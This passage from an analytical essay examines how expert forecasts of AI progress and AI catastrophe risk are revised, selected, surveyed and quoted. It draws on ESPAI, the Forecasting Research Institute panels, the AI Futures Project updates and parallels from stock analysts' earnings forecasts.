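If AI experts behaved this way, the size of the error would depend on whether the evidence was reassuring or alarming. Suppose reassuring evidence warrants halving everyone's odds in the invented panel, but D and E, who gave the highest estimates, don't revise. The median correctly falls to 2.6%, but the mean falls only to 14.6% instead of 9.5%. If alarming evidence instead warrants doubling the odds and A and B don't revise, the mean rises to 22.1%, close to the correct 22.3%. Experts with extreme estimates who don't revise would thus distort the mean mostly by keeping it too high after reassuring evidence.

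It is unclear whether AI experts behave this way. Stock analysts and their clients learn every three months whether the last forecast was wrong. No comparable event shows whether an estimate of extinction risk was too high or too low. Without the embarrassment of a visible error, an expert might find it easier to revise, or might never feel the need to.

Some stock analysts revise their opinions but keep the change out of the forecast that most people see. *Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019) describes a study by Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan of 8,860 analysts, who covered 7,933 companies over 71 quarters. Analysts were more likely to lower than raise the closely watched forecast of current-quarter earnings (19.5% against 13%), but more likely to raise than lower share-price targets and forecasts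 of later earnings (11.2% against 9.3%).

An analyst's price targets and comments also predicted errors in the same analyst's current-quarter forecast, especially when the news was good. Company managers like to beat the published forecast, and analysts depend on managers for information. According to Washington University in St. Louis, analysts therefore left good news out of the headline forecast and gave it to paying clients in other ways. These included higher price targets, higher forecasts for later quarters and optimistic wording, according to the American Accounting Association, which published the study. The consensus ended up too low because analysts included bad news in their forecasts more readily than good news.

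AI experts have no managers hoping to beat their forecasts, so that motive does not apply to them, and we can't infer anything about AI surveys from the size of the effect. But the effect does show that forecasters can take in new evidence without changing the answer that a compiler counts. For example, an AI expert might express growing alarm or growing confidence in interviews while a years-old percentage remains on a published list.

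### AI forecasters who revise at different speeds

The Forecasting Research Institute's matched panel of 264 people is the best available record of how individual AI forecasters revise their estimates. Over nine months, experts on the panel raised their ratings of AI's importance by 2040 by an average of 0.20 levels, superforecasters by 0.39 and members of the public by only 0.07. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

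While 74% of experts stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The small overall rise therefore partly reflects large changes that cancelled out. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the share of matched experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

The 74% who stayed within one level did not necessarily fail to revise, so their share is not a reliable value for *s*. Using it would give a coefficient of about 2.8 and imply that the experts' average had another 0.57 levels to rise. All 264 people answered the question again, and someone who moved from 7.5 to 8.3 is part of the 74%. Others may have reconsidered carefully and concluded that their first answer was still right. The people who moved down evidently interpreted nine months of news differently from those who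 moved up.

Superforecasters began 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below them, closing about half the gap. They may have been catching up with evidence that the experts had already taken into account, or they may have reacted more strongly to the same news. Either way, a combined figure for the whole panel would have risen partly because the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts.

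A few forecasters revise much more often. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published several revisions of its forecasts in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) announced a tentative plan to revise every quarter. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over the previous three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their reasons included newly tested models and a shorter estimated doubling time for METR's time horizon.

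The group made a much larger revision on 10 November. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. At that time, Kokotajlo, the member expecting the fastest progress, saw a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which the group defines as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the members now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

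Revising often did not protect the group from a large surprise, but it did keep the group's forecasts from going uncorrected for a year. But if a compiler puts the group's November forecasts beside other researchers' forecasts from the spring, the average moves sharply towards earlier dates because one small group revised. Readers of the list can't tell whether the other researchers have also changed their minds, or have seen the same METR estimate and found it unconvincing.

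Regular revision can also move dates later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Someone still quoting the original scenario would be using dates that were too early by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate.

### Slow revision or wrong starting beliefs

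Forecasters can underestimate AI progress because they are slow to revise their estimates or because they began with a poor idea of how fast AI was improving. Only slow revision is uneven updating. Asking forecasters again should largely correct it, but if their starting beliefs were wrong, their new answers will also be wrong.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was a member of the LEAP panel and more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems,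 by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Such scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Todd compared people's forecasts with later results, and a forecaster may well have changed their mind in between without anyone asking. Todd, though, blames the starting assumptions. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't appreciate that a rise from 10% to 20% on a test can be as easy as a rise from 2% to 4%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says the later forecasts were more accurate.

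LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon support the same conclusion. In April 2026 the panel answered a new question about the end of the year, so nobody had an old answer to leave in place. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had published doubling-time estimates of 4 and 4.5 months on 2 April, eighteen days before the survey opened. At those rates, the 80% horizon would reach between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The evidence for faster growth was therefore already public, and the experts either hadn't seen it or didn't believe the faster growth would last.

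People who answer a survey for the first time can still rely on old beliefs, so the distinction is not clean-cut. An annual survey run by AI Digest can sharpen it, because respondents were given the current figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

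| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | About 0.6% |

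The median forecast was too low on three of these questions and too high on two. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. A general failure to keep up with AI news would be unlikely to produce such mixed results.

Most of the error in the revenue forecast came from the growth rate that respondents assumed rather than from the outdated input, although some of them may have misread the question. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is $3.2 billion more than the median forecast of $16 billion. Revenue in fact grew almost fivefold, and the median forecast was $14.4 billion too low.

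People answering the survey's SWE-bench question worked from different evidence. OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the top score from 55% to 71.7%, but the organisers updated the reference figure only several weeks after the survey opened. Some people who gave low forecasts appear to have reasoned from the old score. This probably lowered the median, which was still too high. If everyone had used the newer score, the forecast would probably have been less accurate.

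Wrong starting beliefs therefore seem to explain more of the errors that Todd describes than slow revision does. The strongest example is a forecast about mathematics. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers in a December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem comparable in standing to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd took the figure from ESPAI's 2024 round, so at least some of that round's results are public after all. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The researchers therefore seem to have missed by about 28 years on a question they had answered less than two years earlier, and slow revision can't explain much of that error.

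Slow revision still matters after a forecast is published. Many of the researchers who answered in 2024 would surely give an earlier date today, but the 2054 figure will keep circulating until someone surveys them again.

### When a new panel looks like a change of mind

A consensus figure can also change when no expert has revised their estimate. Suppose A leaves the hypothetical panel and a newcomer, F, joins with an estimate of 20%. The median rises from 5% to 20%, although B, C, D and E have not changed their estimates. A reader who sees only the two medians would think that the experts had become much more worried.

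ESPAI's HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, while the survey grew from two venues to six. An obvious explanation for the earlier date is that many researchers revised their forecasts after ChatGPT launched, and AI Impacts describes the months between the rounds as eventful. But the four new venues could also have brought in researchers who had expected HLMI sooner all along.

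Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the new venues with those from the original two and found that their opinions were similar. This is good evidence that the newcomers alone did not bring the combined date forward to 2047. If respondents from the original venues had still expected HLMI around 2060, the newcomers would have had to give dates well before 2047, and the comparison would have shown a wide gap.

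They also tested whether the change was statistically significant, using respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. The probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was about 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for FAOL. Chance variation in sampling is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't show whether the two rounds surveyed different kinds of people.

Question format does not explain the shift either. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and those who gave years for fixed probabilities expected it within 17. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so no mixture of the two formats could have produced the change.

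Other differences between the rounds are harder to rule out. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A rise in the share of Asian-educated respondents would therefore bring the date forward even if nobody changed their mind. The similarity between old and new venues makes a large effect of this kind less likely, but the mix of authors publishing at the original two venues may also have changed between 2022 and 2023.

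Forecasts for the survey's narrower questions changed much less than the forecast for HLMI. For the 32 tasks that appeared in identical form in both rounds, the expected date came forward by an average of one year, and 11 moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks to be achieved within a decade, so the dates could not come forward as much. Still, the thirteen-year shift in HLMI is not a good measure of how far researchers' expectations changed in general.

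ESPAI's dates have not shifted steadily, as they would if experts were slowly catching up. The FAOL date moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Three rounds at uneven intervals are too few for a proper test, and a burst of important news after 2022 would explain the sudden change at least as well as slow revision would.

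The shift from 2060 to 2047 was therefore probably a real change of opinion among AI researchers, with some unknown part due to differences in who answered. But each round surveyed a new sample, so we can't tell from the results how many individuals changed their estimates. Nearly everyone may have moved by about a decade, or a minority may have moved by several decades while the rest didn't move.

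## Selective inclusion: whose estimates are counted

An expert's estimate can influence a legislator only if an organiser invites the expert, the expert answers, a compiler keeps the answer, and somebody quotes the result. The consensus figure will be higher than the group's real opinion if people with high estimates get through any of these steps more easily than people with low ones, and lower if they get through less easily. This can happen even when every estimate is up to date.

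Earnings data are most useful for studying how compilers choose which forecasts to count, because researchers can compare the forecasts that I/B/E/S includes with those it leaves out. Researchers can learn more from AI surveys about who is invited and who replies.

### How I/B/E/S chose which forecasts to count

According to its marketing materials, I/B/E/S removes a forecast from the consensus either because it is stale or because it uses a different accounting basis from most others for the same company. Zachary Kaplan, Xiumin Martin and Yifang Xie tested this claim in *Truncating Optimism* (*Journal of Accounting Research*). They found that I/B/E/S kept about half of the stale forecasts it claimed to remove, and that it also enforced the accounting rule selectively. They summarise their results in *How Optimistic Earnings Forecasts Are Kept in Check* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

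I/B/E/S privately acknowledged that it makes a subjective judgement about the quality of each forecast. It uses information from the companies themselves to make these judgements, according to interviews with I/B/E/S and with companies' investor relations officers. Companies benefit from a lower consensus because it is easier for them to beat.

Kaplan, Martin and Xie therefore checked whether I/B/E/S removed optimistic forecasts more often than its stated rules would explain. They found that it did, and that it was about ten times as likely to remove an optimistic forecast when doing so would let the company meet or beat the consensus. This increase is relative, so if I/B/E/S normally removed one optimistic forecast in 200, for example, it would remove one in 20 in these cases.

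The effect was stronger when managers had more to gain, because their pay depended more on the share price or because company insiders later sold more shares. It was also stronger when managers had more influence over I/B/E/S. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers saw which forecasts disappeared and who benefited, but not what companies told I/B/E/S. Still, careless record-keeping would not lead to more removals at the companies whose managers had the most to gain.

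### Why the removals made the consensus more accurate

Kaplan, Martin and Xie found that the removals made the consensus more accurate, even though companies had helped to edit it in their own favour. They attribute this to companies mostly complaining about optimistic forecasts that really were poor. Companies deal with I/B/E/S repeatedly, which probably discourages them from misleading it.

Suppose five analysts forecast earnings of $1.00, $1.01, $1.02, $1.03 and $1.14 a share, and the company is about to report $1.02. The mean forecast is $1.04, so the company will miss it by two cents. If the company persuades I/B/E/S to drop the $1.14 forecast, the mean falls to $1.015. The company then beats the consensus by half a cent, and the consensus is also closer to the actual earnings than it was before.

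Unlike the analysts, the company also had a good idea of what it was going to report. If removing one forecast moves the mean from above the reported earnings to below them, that forecast must have been too high. So a company's complaint can be selfish and still contain useful information.

Removing forecasts from only one side does not always make the mean more accurate, though. Suppose a sixth analyst had forecast $0.95. The mean of all six forecasts is $1.025, only half a cent too high, because the errors of the two worst forecasts partly cancel out. The company has no reason to complain about the $0.95 forecast. If I/B/E/S drops only the $1.14 forecast, the company beats the consensus again, but the mean falls to $1.002, almost two cents too low.

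The gain in accuracy is therefore unlikely to carry over to AI risk, where nobody who compiles estimates of catastrophe knows the outcome in advance. In the invented panel, dropping E's 50% as too extreme lowers the median from 5% to 3%, while dropping A's 0.1% instead raises it to 12.5%. Either decision might bring the median closer to the truth, but nobody could check whether it did.

### A record that changed after the fact

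Outsiders can check a compiler's choices only if the record of individual forecasts stays the same. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2008) studied the I/B/E/S database of analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares, not its earnings forecasts. They compared seven copies of the database that they had downloaded between 2000 and 2007. The historical records should have been identical in every copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of them differed from one download to the next.

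Across all the downloads, 131,417 records disappeared and 74,218 new ones appeared for past dates. Another 15,825 had a different rating, and 23,838 had lost the analyst's name. The database's owner, Thomson Financial, told clients that data-handling errors had caused these changes. Some brokerage firms had also asked the company to convert their old ratings to a new scale.

The changes were not random, since recommendations far from the consensus were overrepresented among the affected records in every download. Compared with a corrected version from 2007, the affected records were too optimistic in the copies from 2000 to 2002 and too pessimistic in those from 2003 to 2005. Researchers studying the same years could therefore get different results from different copies. The average rise in share prices in the three days around an upgrade was 2.30% in the 2004 copy and 3.02% in the 2007 copy.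 When Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated three standard tests on the different copies, they found that the errors generally changed the size of the effects without reversing them.

The I/B/E/S file of individual earnings forecasts changed too. Of roughly 1.97 million annual forecasts in the 2009 version, about 230,000 were missing from the 2015 version, which also contained about 118,000 new ones for the same years. The forecasts in the newer version were more accurate and less biased, so anyone using it to judge analysts' past performance would have been too generous. The separate file of consensus figures hardly changed, so a consensus can stay stable even when the list of forecasts that is supposed to explain it changes substantially.

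AI Impacts has put ESPAI's anonymised answers and its full list of questions online, so other researchers can recompute the 2023 results. Lists of p(doom) estimates are harder to check because a reader usually sees only the current version and can't tell which names the compiler has added or dropped.

### Whom the organisers invite

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts invited every author it could reach from the six venues, about 20,000 people. This rule left the organisers little room to favour one side, but it excluded many people with relevant knowledge, such as AI company engineers who don't publish and philosophers who write only about AI risk.

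A survey of invited leaders in AI safety produced much higher estimates. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The published results, from 59 people, had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median.

The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserved dedicated work. Critics of the survey argued that the summit also underrepresented some groups within the field, such as academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have given lower estimates, and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have given higher ones. It is therefore unclear whether 25% is too high or too low even as a summary of what people working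 on AI risk believe.

The same selection affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The attendees' median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033, fourteen years before ESPAI's date for HLMI. The summit's survey used a less demanding definition, an AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and took place more than two years later. But people who think such AI is far away also have less reason to make AI safety their career, so they are less likely to become leaders in the field.

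The leaders may still be right despite this selection, since people who work on a problem full time may understand it better. But AI Impacts reports that ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If careful thought alone were enough to raise an estimate from 5% to 25%, the difference within ESPAI should have been much larger. More of the gap probably comes from who chooses this career, who gets invited to the summit, and how the questions differed.

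The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 allows a closer comparison because it asked about nearly the same outcome as ESPAI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 38% gave 10% or more. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest respondents' views as fairly common in the AI safety community. These respondents also answered more than a year after ESPAI's, but researchers' average concern had fallen between ESPAI's two previous rounds. Who took part is therefore more likely than timing to explain most of the difference.

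### Who answers

In 2023, 2,778 people answered ESPAI, 15% of those AI Impacts contacted. The rate in 2022 was 17%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A rate of 15% is therefore normal for a survey of this size, but it leaves the opinions of the other 85% unknown.

In the 2023 round, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. They made up about 9% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who hold that view could be anywhere from 9%, if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 5%, to 94%, if they all would have answered 5% or more.

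We can get a more useful range by asking how much more likely one group was to reply than the other. Suppose that people with high estimates were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, and that they make up a share *q* of the respondents. Their true share of the people invited is then:

true share = *q* / (*q* + *k* × (1 − *q*))

For example, if half of the respondents put the risk above 5%, and such people were twice as likely to answer, the true share among those invited is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5), or one third. Suppose an organiser invites 300 experts, 100 of whom put the risk above 5%. If 20% of these 100 reply and 10% of the other 200 do, the organiser receives 20 answers from each group and reports that half of the experts put the risk above 5%.

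The formula doesn't include the overall response rate. A survey with a 4% response rate is no worse than one with 15% if concerned and unconcerned people reply at the same relative rates in both. A high response rate helps because it limits how different those rates can be. If almost everyone replies, no group can be twice as likely to reply as another.

The table applies the formula to ESPAI's 2023 results, where 58% of respondents gave a risk estimate of at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. The first column compares respondents whose estimates were at or above the threshold with those below it.

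| How likely people with higher estimates were to reply | True share at 5% or more | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely as others | 73% | 55% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.4 times as likely | 50% | 30% |
| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 32% | 17% |

Modest non-response bias could change the headline median. If researchers whose estimates were 5% or higher were just over 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, the true median would be below 5%. If those at 10% or higher were about 0.6 times as likely to reply as the others, the true median would be 10%. But even if concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply, about four in ten researchers would give at least 5% and almost a quarter at least 10%. Serious concern would be rare among AI researchers only if the bias were extreme.

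### How much non-response bias ESPAI could have

AI Impacts described the subject of its 2023 survey as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk in the invitation, so people were less likely to avoid the survey because it covered risk. It also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, which helps bring in people who have no strong interest in the subject.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how ESPAI framed its questions about extinction. It also reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. If many sceptics did the same, ESPAI's figures would be too high.

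However, this kind of refusal can't have had a very large effect. AI Impacts reports that only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, many of them probably before the third page, the first to mention extinction. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% of those who answered to 49% of those who looked. Even this worst case would only just move the median below 5%.

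Some people may also have declined before looking at the survey, perhaps because they recognised the organisers or remembered an earlier round. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from research of this kind. AI Impacts guesses that such objections could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but thinks this unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents had declined for this reason, and all of them would have answered below 5%, the true share answering 5% or more would be about 53%, and the median would not change.

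People concerned about AI may also have been especially keen to reply. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts also found that among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" (a few conversations at most), the median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of human power was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

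This is the best evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% figure, because people who had barely thought about the risk had little reason to seek out a survey about it. It doesn't rule out other kinds of bias, though. People who dislike speculative questions may skip the survey however little they have thought about the risk, and they may also tend to give low estimates.

The other measured differences in response rates have mixed effects on the risk figures. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Including more of them would probably lower the figures, but only slightly, because women made up about a tenth of the people invited. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would raise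 the figures.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that concerned researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, but a ratio of 1.4 is harder to rule out. The median of 5% is therefore less certain than the finding that many AI researchers see a serious risk.

### Why 5%, 25% and 3% can all be right

Another large survey seems to contradict ESPAI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the public debate about AI reflected their opinions. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Reportedly, only about 3% named existential risk.

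This counts people's greatest worries and does not estimate probability. Expert D in the invented panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but might still be most worried about AI-generated misinformation, which is already happening. The same opinions would then count as evidence of serious concern in ESPAI and of little concern in the other survey.

ESPAI's respondents held the same combination of views. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, more than for any other scenario. The same sample's median probability for outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5%. Most respondents would presumably not have named extinction if asked for their greatest worry.

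People who are optimistic about AI can also think disaster fairly likely. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents to O'Donovan's survey thought that AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse. In ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The optimists who did so were about a third of all respondents, and more than half of those who gave 5% or more.

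The three surveys therefore disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers, 15% of those contacted | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | Median 5% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
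| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, about 4% of those contacted | Share naming existential risk as their greatest worry | Reportedly about 3% |

The summit's question didn't mention AI, so its 25% figure also covers dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant risk. ESPAI's question concerned only the effects of HLMI and, unlike the summit's, set no deadline.

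The organisers of the summit survey and of O'Donovan's survey also left out some answers. The summit's organisers published only the answers of people who agreed to share them. AI Impacts states that O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. If so, they left out about 1,000 people and counted 4,260. AI Impacts also criticises them for not being transparent about how they chose whom to contact, and for apparently not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts runs a competing survey and so has an interest in the comparison, but other researchers can check these factual claims. Excluding completed surveys can be good practice, for example if some respondents turn out not to be AI researchers. To judge whether it changed the results, we would need to know how the excluded people answered.

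### The dispute over "half of AI researchers"

In 2022 and 2023, several well-known commentators claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The technology critic Tristan Harris made this a central argument of a popular talk, and the physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in *Time*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that the survey behind the claim had covered more than 700 leading academics.

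Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk to a single question in ESPAI's 2022 round. AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. Only 162 of them answered the question, which asked for the probability that humans' inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Half of them (81) gave 10% or more. Sundin concluded that the question's 4% response rate was too low to support any general claim about AI researchers.

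AI Impacts replies that it gave most questions only to random subsets of respondents, so most never saw this one. In 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. Sundin's 4% therefore depends on counting hundreds of respondents as having declined a question they never saw. The relevant response rate is the 17% for the whole survey.

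Asking only a subset makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, the 95% margin of error around 50% is about 8 percentage points either way. In 2023, AI Impacts asked the same question again and 661 people answered. Of these, 51% gave an estimate of 10% or more, almost the same share as before, so the earlier result was probably not an accident of the small sample.

AI Impacts' reply is weaker on people who abandoned the survey. It cites the 95% completion rate from 2023, but the disputed claim rested on the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished. In that round, AI Impacts also asked everyone a broader question about extremely bad outcomes, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered it. Of these, 48% gave a probability of 10% or more. If everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, the share would have been 36%. This is a worst case, since people abandon surveys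 for many reasons, but the missing answers leave more room for error than the 2023 completion rate suggests.

Sundin's criticism of how people used the survey is stronger than his criticism of the response rate. A similar question, which asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, had 149 answers and a median of 5%, half the median for the question about control. Harris and Tegmark quoted the higher result. Harari's figure of 738 was also wrong for this question, because it included everyone who had answered any part of the survey. All 738 were authors at two machine-learning conferences, and Sundin did not consider them representative of AI researchers. The 2023 round partly addresses this objection, since respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions.

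### Which results people quote

Anyone quoting ESPAI's 2023 results can choose between several figures, all of them accurate.

| What respondents gave | Share of respondents | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 38% | 2,704 |
| At least 10% to extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 41% | 655 |
| The same, without a deadline | 47% | 1,321 |
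| The same, through humans' inability to control AI | 51% | 661 |
| A higher chance to good outcomes than to bad ones | 68% | 2,704 |

A speaker can alarm an audience by saying that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction or disempowerment, or reassure it by saying that two-thirds expect AI to do more good than harm. Sundin illustrates this with the 2022 results by suggesting a deliberately absurd headline, a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise. Respondents gave, on average, 24% to an extremely good outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, so the headline would have had about as much support as many of the frightening ones.

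Quoting an old survey round can also be selective. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, quotes the 2022 finding that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, the figure for the same question was 38%, from almost five times as many people, and AI Impacts had published it in January 2024. The page also attributes the 48% to all 738 respondents, although only 559 answered that question. The 48% is accurate for 2022, but it is higher and less reliable than the 2023 figure.

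Headlines can leave out the range of opinion. In January 2024, the Washington Examiner reported the new round under the headline *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). The article explains that a majority of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, but a reader who sees only the headline would think that researchers in general had reached this conclusion, although 42% of respondents put the chance below 5%.

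A newer survey should be read with the same care. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI's 2023 round, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower rate, while 39% chose a faster one and 27% chose the current speed.

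Researchers may well have become more cautious in those three years, given how fast AI has advanced. But ESPAI asked what would make people optimistic, not which policy they favoured, and it did not offer stopping as an option. The new survey may also have reached a different group of researchers. To show that opinion had shifted from 35% to more than half, its organisers would have to put ESPAI's question to a similar sample or ask the same people again.

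## Question wording: what the percentage refers to

Averaging experts' answers makes sense only if the experts answered the same question. Percentages look alike whatever they measure, so a compiler can easily combine answers to different questions. The meaning of a respondent's "5%" depends on the event, the deadline, any assumption in the question and the required answer format.

Suppose the five experts on the invented panel gave their answers for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and each thinks extinction is a quarter as likely. (The AI experts' medians in the XPT, 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, have the same ratio.) The table shows the combined figure if some of them answer about extinction and the rest about catastrophe.

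| Who answers about extinction | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 15.2% |
| Only D and E | 5% | 4.7% |
| Only A, B and C | 1.25% | 14.3% |
| Everyone | 1.25% | 3.8% |

The experts hold the same beliefs in every row. Lists of p(doom) estimates can mix different events in this way, and a reader who sees only names and percentages can't tell which event each percentage refers to.

### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

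Some of ESPAI's risk questions cover both human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts chose this wording to include futures in which people survive but humanity has effectively lost everything. It acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Describing the result as "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore probably overstates how likely these researchers think extinction is.

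A small change in wording also produced logically inconsistent estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group of researchers for the chance of AI causing extinction or disempowerment, and another for the chance of "human inability to control" AI causing the same outcome. The median answers were 5% and 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the second estimate should be no higher than the first. No individual was inconsistent, since different people answered the two questions.

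The medians exaggerate the difference between the two questions. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control, a gap that could be due to chance. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half. Naming a cause may also have made disaster easier to imagine, but any such effect is smaller than the gap between the medians.

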